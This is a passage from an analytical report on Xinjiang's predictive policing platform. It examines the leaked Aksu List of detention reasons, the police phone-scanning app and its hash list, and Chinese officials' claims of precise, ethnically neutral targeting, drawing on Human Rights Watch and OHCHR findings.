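There is also some evidence of the platform outside Xinjiang. According to a January 2020 procurement document, CETC, the state contractor behind the original, built a system of the same name in Yinchuan for 281 million yuan (nearly US$43 million). Yinchuan is the capital of Ningxia, which has China's highest concentration of Hui, a non-Turkic Muslim people. The document doesn't show whether the Yinchuan system sends out names for detention. Human Rights Watch calls the evidence preliminary and says it is unclear how the authorities use the system.

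More recent evidence shows that similar technology is spreading, but not whether the original platform still runs. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, examined surveillance purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong and found the same architecture in all four. The main buyers were police bureaus, which were acquiring biometric equipment that uses AI. The study draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*. Its summary refers to predictive policing platforms in general and does not name the Xinjiang one. Pei's warning applies here too, because purchase records show what police bought but little about how they use it. The former civil servant who went along with the police officer's arrest told Kang that every city in China was copying "the Xinjiang model", though he seems to have been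 generalising from the cameras and checkpoints around his home in the east.

According to Grose's *The Patient Labor of Assimilation*, the camps have closed and long prison sentences have replaced short-term internment. But Zenz (2026), in *Xinjiang's repression of Uyghurs has evolved, not ended*, reports from insider testimony that quotas returned in early 2023, when local authorities received orders to detain set numbers of Uyghurs for short periods. Missing a state ceremony or owning fitness equipment could be enough to get someone detained. Labour transfers also continued in 2023, and the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *Forced Labor in Xinjiang* (2025) describes a newer "Unemployment Monitoring and Early Warning" system that in effect keeps workers from leaving their jobs.

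## The behaviours recorded as reasons and the claim of precise targeting

The Aksu List has one column for why the platform flagged a person and another for why officials detained them. Human Rights Watch found that most of the flags concerned relationships or communications. Many people were related to someone the authorities considered suspicious, or had travelled or stayed with such a person. The organisation gives numbers only for terrorism and extremism, not for these reasons.

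The behaviours in the table come from Human Rights Watch's analysis, with some regrouping. Human Rights Watch does not explain how officials learned of each behaviour, so the last column is inferred from the kinds of data the platform and the police collected.

| Group | What the entries record | Probable origin of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Religious practice | Studying, reciting or preaching the Quran without state permission, or listening to such preaching; letting one's children study it; a veil, burqa or long beard; an unapproved pilgrimage to Mecca; *hijra*, migration to escape religious persecution | Neighbours, home visits, questioning; travel records for the pilgrimage |
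| Marriage and children | More children than the birth limits allow; marriage below the legal age (22 for men, 20 for women), by Islamic contract or to several wives; divorce outside the legal process | Official registers, home visits |
| Ties to other people | Calls from abroad; relatives in groups the authorities call terrorist, including two or so local to Aksu; travelling or staying with a suspect | Phone records, household registers, checkpoints |
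| Software | The file-sharing app Zapya above all; also virtual private networks (VPNs), Skype and imo | Phone searches, network data |
| Travel | Trips to Turkey, Afghanistan, Saudi Arabia or Kyrgyzstan; trips to Ürümqi, Kashgar, Beijing or Shanghai; leaving without telling officials; no fixed address | Border, transport and checkpoint records; local officials |
| Going "off grid" | Switching a phone off repeatedly; disappearing for a time | Phone signals, checkpoints |
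| Mismatched identity | A phone number or ID card in another name; more than one household registration; falsified documents | Comparison of databases |
| "Extremism" | Downloading "extremist" recordings; "extremist thoughts" | Phone searches for the recordings; questioning for the thoughts |
| Past punishment | Earlier detention or conviction, for ordinary or political crimes | Police and court files |
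| Resisting officials | Opposing policies or "management"; in one case, not paying rent on land | Local officials |
| Vague labels | "Generally untrustworthy", "complex social ties", "unstable thoughts", "improper relations", "born after the 1980s" | Officials' opinions; ID records for age |

### Databases and memories

A computer could have produced much of this list without anyone looking into the person concerned. Phone companies hold call records, a phone search turns up apps, and comparing two registers reveals a SIM card in someone else's name. Such matching can also go badly wrong. One person on the list had only lost an ID card, which somebody else then used.

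Other entries require a human observer, because no sensor detects "unstable thoughts" and an affair would probably be recorded on the platform only if somebody reported it.

The sources of the oldest entries are harder to identify. Officials sent one man to a camp for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and for having "let his wife wear a veil" in the early 2000s. They detained a woman for going to Kashgar once and staying overnight in Hotan once, both in 2013. Human Rights Watch takes such cases as evidence of broad surveillance going back decades. That seems right for the woman, since a hotel or transport record could have preserved both trips, and Kang reports that Chinese police receive hotel bookings and train tickets. The trips came three years before the platform's first procurement notices, so if the platform found them, it did so in older records. But no phone or camera would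 have captured the man's religious study in the 1980s. Officials may have learned of it from a neighbour, an old file or his own admission under questioning.

When a visiting official noted a veil, that observation went into the platform's data and could later contribute to a flag, so the source of a fact doesn't settle who made the selection. OHCHR describes a similar mixture, in which the authorities could automatically monitor and flag religious downloads or contact with people abroad, while police also collected information from community informants.

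Human Rights Watch translates the label about age as "born after the 1980s", but the Chinese phrase it quotes refers to untrustworthy people born in the 1980s or 1990s, who were roughly 19 to 38 years old in 2018. Youth alone may therefore not have been the reason. However, "untrustworthy" is an official's opinion and doesn't identify anything the person did.

### The trigger and the stated ground

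Most of these reasons probably come from column F, which appears to hold the officials' grounds for detention. These grounds may differ from what triggered the flag. For example, the platform might have flagged a woman because of a foreign call, and an official might then have visited her, noticed her veil and written that down. Someone who read only column F would wrongly conclude that the platform had flagged her for the veil.

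Human Rights Watch presents its list as behaviour "the authorities consider" suspicious, not as a set of rules in the software. Ms. T's case, which involved foreign calls, is the only published one in which it is reasonably clear why the platform itself flagged someone.

The Jakarta Post reported that many rows give only the flag as the ground for detention. Officials may have regarded a flag as sufficient, or they may have seen no need to repeat what was already in the neighbouring column. If the first explanation is right, nobody made an independent case for those detentions, but the published material doesn't show which explanation is right.

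### Lawful or only non-violent?

Human Rights Watch concludes that the platform leads mainly to detentions for "everyday lawful, non-violent behavior". The term "non-violent" fits the published reasons well. The entry closest to violence concerns a man whom police had held for 15 days in 2014 for carrying a knife and not "properly explaining" the incident. Officials later sent him to a camp over the same matter.

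The claim that the behaviours were lawful is less secure than the claim that they were non-violent. Exceeding the birth limits, marrying under age, polygamy and falsifying documents all broke Chinese law. Human Rights Watch does not say how many entries involve such breaches, and the number could be large. In the Karakax List, breaches of birth limits were the most common reason. The share of people on the Aksu List who had done nothing unlawful may therefore be noticeably smaller than the share who had done nothing violent.

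This weakens the wording more than the complaint. The ordinary penalty for exceeding the birth limits was a payment, not indefinite confinement. According to OHCHR, a 2017 regional regulation on "de-extremification" listed deliberately undermining family planning as one of 15 "primary expressions" of extremism. A couple with too many children therefore faced the usual sanction and could also face re-education as extremists. Oddly, Human Rights Watch's analysis classes large families and under-age marriages as "practicing Islam", which comes close to the government's view of them.

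### Terrorism, extremism and guilt by association

Officials gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for about 10 per cent of the detentions, or a little over 200 people. Human Rights Watch divides them by what the entries say:

- About one in five, or roughly 40 people, had allegedly downloaded or shared "terrorism" or "extremism" content.
- About four in five, or roughly 160 people, were related to someone who had done so, or to someone in detention for terrorism or extremism.

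Only about 2 per cent of the people on the list had a terrorism or extremism label because of something they had supposedly done themselves. The others with such a label had it because of a relative's stated offence. There are about four of these relatives for each person accused over content, although some of them must have been labelled because of people who are not on the list.

The authorities did not allege that any of the 200 had committed, incited, supported or plotted violence. The government's stated policy may partly explain this, since, as OHCHR describes it, the policy reserved the camps for "minor" cases and sent serious ones to the criminal courts. Practice was looser, however. An official Human Rights Watch interviewed in 2019 said that in the early days people who had joined riots or funded a banned group also went to the camps. Adding the criminal suspects would not change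 the proportions much either. In the June 2017 week for which figures exist, officials criminally detained about 3 per cent of the people the platform flagged.

The cases of the roughly 40 people accused over content are the hardest to assess. International law lets governments prosecute speech that directly encourages a crime and is intended or likely to lead to one. Human Rights Watch argues that punishing people for merely justifying or glorifying terrorism goes too far. The Aksu List doesn't describe the recordings, so it is impossible to tell whether any of these people had shared a call to violence, a beheading video or a sermon.

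### What the police searched phones for

In May 2023 Human Rights Watch published a study that gives some idea of what such recordings might have been. It used the leaked Ürümqi police database that The Intercept had reported on two years earlier. In a previously unanalysed part of it, researchers found a master list of about 50,000 photo, audio and video files that the police classed as "violent and terrorist".

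As of March 2018, the list held each file's name, size, type and MD5 hash. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents, so identical copies have the same hash even if their names differ. Ürümqi police forced residents to install an app called Jingwang Weishi, which compared the files on a phone with the list and reported any match. It could recognise only files already on the list, so it made no prediction about the phone's owner.

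A related table held the app's results. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones, in a city of 3.5 million people. It found about 11,000 matches, involving just over 1,000 different files, on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860 of those searched.

Human Rights Watch sorted the matches by file name and by the labels the police had given them. The results differ greatly depending on whether one counts files or phones.

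| Content | Share of the 1,000 matched files | Share of the 1,400 phones |
|---|---|---|
| Common religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome | nearly 9% | nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Overtly political | not given | 6% |
| Unidentified | 28% | 48% |

The phone column adds up to more than 100 per cent because one phone could hold several kinds of file. The two columns probably differ because the religious files included readings of all 114 chapters of the Quran. One devout person with a complete set could account for over a hundred different files, while a single gruesome video could have spread to hundreds of phones.

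The organisation's summary leads with the 57 per cent figure. The phone figures are more relevant to whom the police would interrogate, and they are less favourable to its argument. About three and a half times as many phones held violent or gruesome material as held ordinary religious material. The "violent or gruesome" category is wide, though, and includes footage of Mexican drug cartels. Only 4 per cent of the phones held anything that called for violence. The master list also contained wedding songs, a documentary about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and two episodes of a popular Chinese travel show that mentioned the war in Syria.

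Some of the roughly 40 people on the Aksu List may therefore have had horrible videos on their phones, and others may have had recordings of the Quran. The study covers Ürümqi, not Aksu, but police elsewhere seem to have used the same list of file hashes. All but 29 of the hashes also appear in an app that Xinjiang police installed on travellers' phones at border crossings and that The New York Times reverse-engineered in 2019.

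Sharing a harmless recording could lead to prison. One man told Human Rights Watch about a 60-year-old cellmate who had sent his daughter an audio recording of an Islamic teaching, which she passed to a friend. The father received six years in prison and the daughter three. This is a second-hand account of a single case, but it matches a pattern in the list, where suspicion over a file extends to the person's relatives.

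### The claim of precision

Chinese authorities have described technologies like the platform as "sophisticated" and "predictive" tools that target criminals "with precision". Human Rights Watch argues that the Aksu List contradicts this. Its researcher Maya Wang called predictive policing platforms "a pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for the repression of Turkic Muslims.

In statistics, precision is the share of the people selected by a method who really belong to the group it is meant to identify. A method that selects a large part of the population will have low precision unless real threats are very common. Leaked files cited by OHCHR indicate that in 2018 more than 12 per cent of ethnic minority adults in Konasheher County were in some form of detention. Suppose that as many as one in 200 of those adults had been involved in violence, and that officials caught every one of them. Out of every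 1,000 adults, officials would have detained about 120, of whom 5 were real threats, a precision of about 4 per cent. The one in 200 figure is hypothetical, and not every detention began with the platform, but no plausible figure would make detention on this scale precise.

The government's own figures are also hard to reconcile with the claim of precise targeting. The government stated in a 2019 white paper, quoted by OHCHR, that Xinjiang had arrested 12,995 terrorists since 2014. In one week of June 2017, officials in southern Xinjiang sent 15,683 people flagged by the platform to camps. If those people were terrorists, officials found more of them in that week than the government reported arresting in about five years. If the platform flagged people for something milder, such as disloyalty or religious habits, the claim of precisely targeting criminals is misleading.

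The government also points out that Xinjiang has had no terrorist incidents since 2016. Even if the detentions contributed to that, it does not show that they were precisely targeted, since locking up a tenth of the adults might prevent an attack even if officials chose them badly.

### "Not aimed at any particular ethnic group"

Officials also deny that their surveillance singles out Uyghurs. The day after the Aksu List analysis appeared, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about American computer chips in Chinese police systems and about software that alerts police to Uyghur faces. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on December 10, 2020* (2020), Hua replied that using big data to improve "social governance" was common internationally and that cameras in Xinjiang's public places were "not aimed at monitoring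 any particular ethnic group". Hua did not mention the platform. In 2025 the Xinjiang government gave Kang a broader statement, saying that surveillance in the region serves to stop terrorism and other crime, that it targets no ethnic group, and that the authorities respect people's privacy and rights.

A rule can have an ethnic effect without mentioning ethnicity. Hardly any Han Chinese go to Mecca or marry by Islamic contract, so a search for people who do will find Muslims. OHCHR reasoned similarly. It noted that the criteria for sending people to the camps rested largely on ethnic, religious and cultural identity and its expression, and saw a "significant concern" that officials applied them in a discriminatory way.

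Some of the behaviours recorded as reasons for detention are neutral. People of every ethnicity use VPNs, borrow SIM cards and switch off their phones, yet the Aksu List appears to name only Uyghurs. Either the platform searched only some residents, or officials excused the others.

### From one list to the whole system

Human Rights Watch extends its conclusion from one part of Aksu to everyone the platform flags. A random sample of 2,000 detainees would be large enough to measure most proportions to within about two percentage points, but the list is not a random sample. It comes from one locality, where a local quota, a zealous official or a case against a local group could have shaped the reasons recorded for detention. It also leaves out everyone the platform flagged but officials let go.

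Human Rights Watch's *China's Big Brother App* (2019) had already described how people in Xinjiang were commonly detained for buying a new SIM card or growing a beard. A witness told Kang of seeing tags such as "Goes out at night" and "Overseas phone" on an official's screen in Ürümqi in 2017.

The UN assessment of August 2022 is the most useful comparison because it did not rely on the Aksu List. OHCHR interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in facilities in Xinjiang. Former detainees gave reasons such as travel, foreign connections and having downloaded WhatsApp. Others had heard only that they were on a list or that there was a quota to fill. The office found similar "innocuous reasons" in the Karakax List, including wearing a veil, having too many children, and applying for a passport but not leaving the country. People who have left China are more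 likely to have foreign connections, so the interviews probably overstate how common that reason was. But they do show that the kinds of reasons on the Aksu List were not unique to Aksu.

The assessment also shows that many of the criteria are older than the platform. In December 2014 local authorities reportedly began distributing a list of 75 signs of religious extremism, including big beards on young and middle-aged men, resisting current policies, and suddenly giving up drinking and smoking. OHCHR found that such indicators did not appear to rest on empirical evidence of a link to terrorism or violent extremism. This supports the "pseudo-scientific" part of Wang's phrase. Even software that detects beards and foreign calls without error can't reliably identify terrorists if those signs are unrelated to terrorism.

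Good evidence therefore supports the broad claim that officials across Xinjiang sent many people to camps for non-violent and often lawful behaviour, and that the platform helped them find some of those people. "Vast majority" is plausible for people sent to camps, but nobody has measured the proportion across the region. The 10 per cent figure for terrorism and extremism shouldn't be applied elsewhere.

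The two organisations also ask for different things. Human Rights Watch wants the government to shut the platform down at once, delete all the data it has collected and release everyone arbitrarily detained in the region. OHCHR, which concluded that there had been large-scale arbitrary detention and possibly crimes against humanity, also calls for releases, but it asks only that surveillance meet strict tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. In principle, a reformed platform could continue under those tests, but its operators would have to justify each kind of data they collected and could no longer treat a phone call from a sister abroad as a sign of danger.
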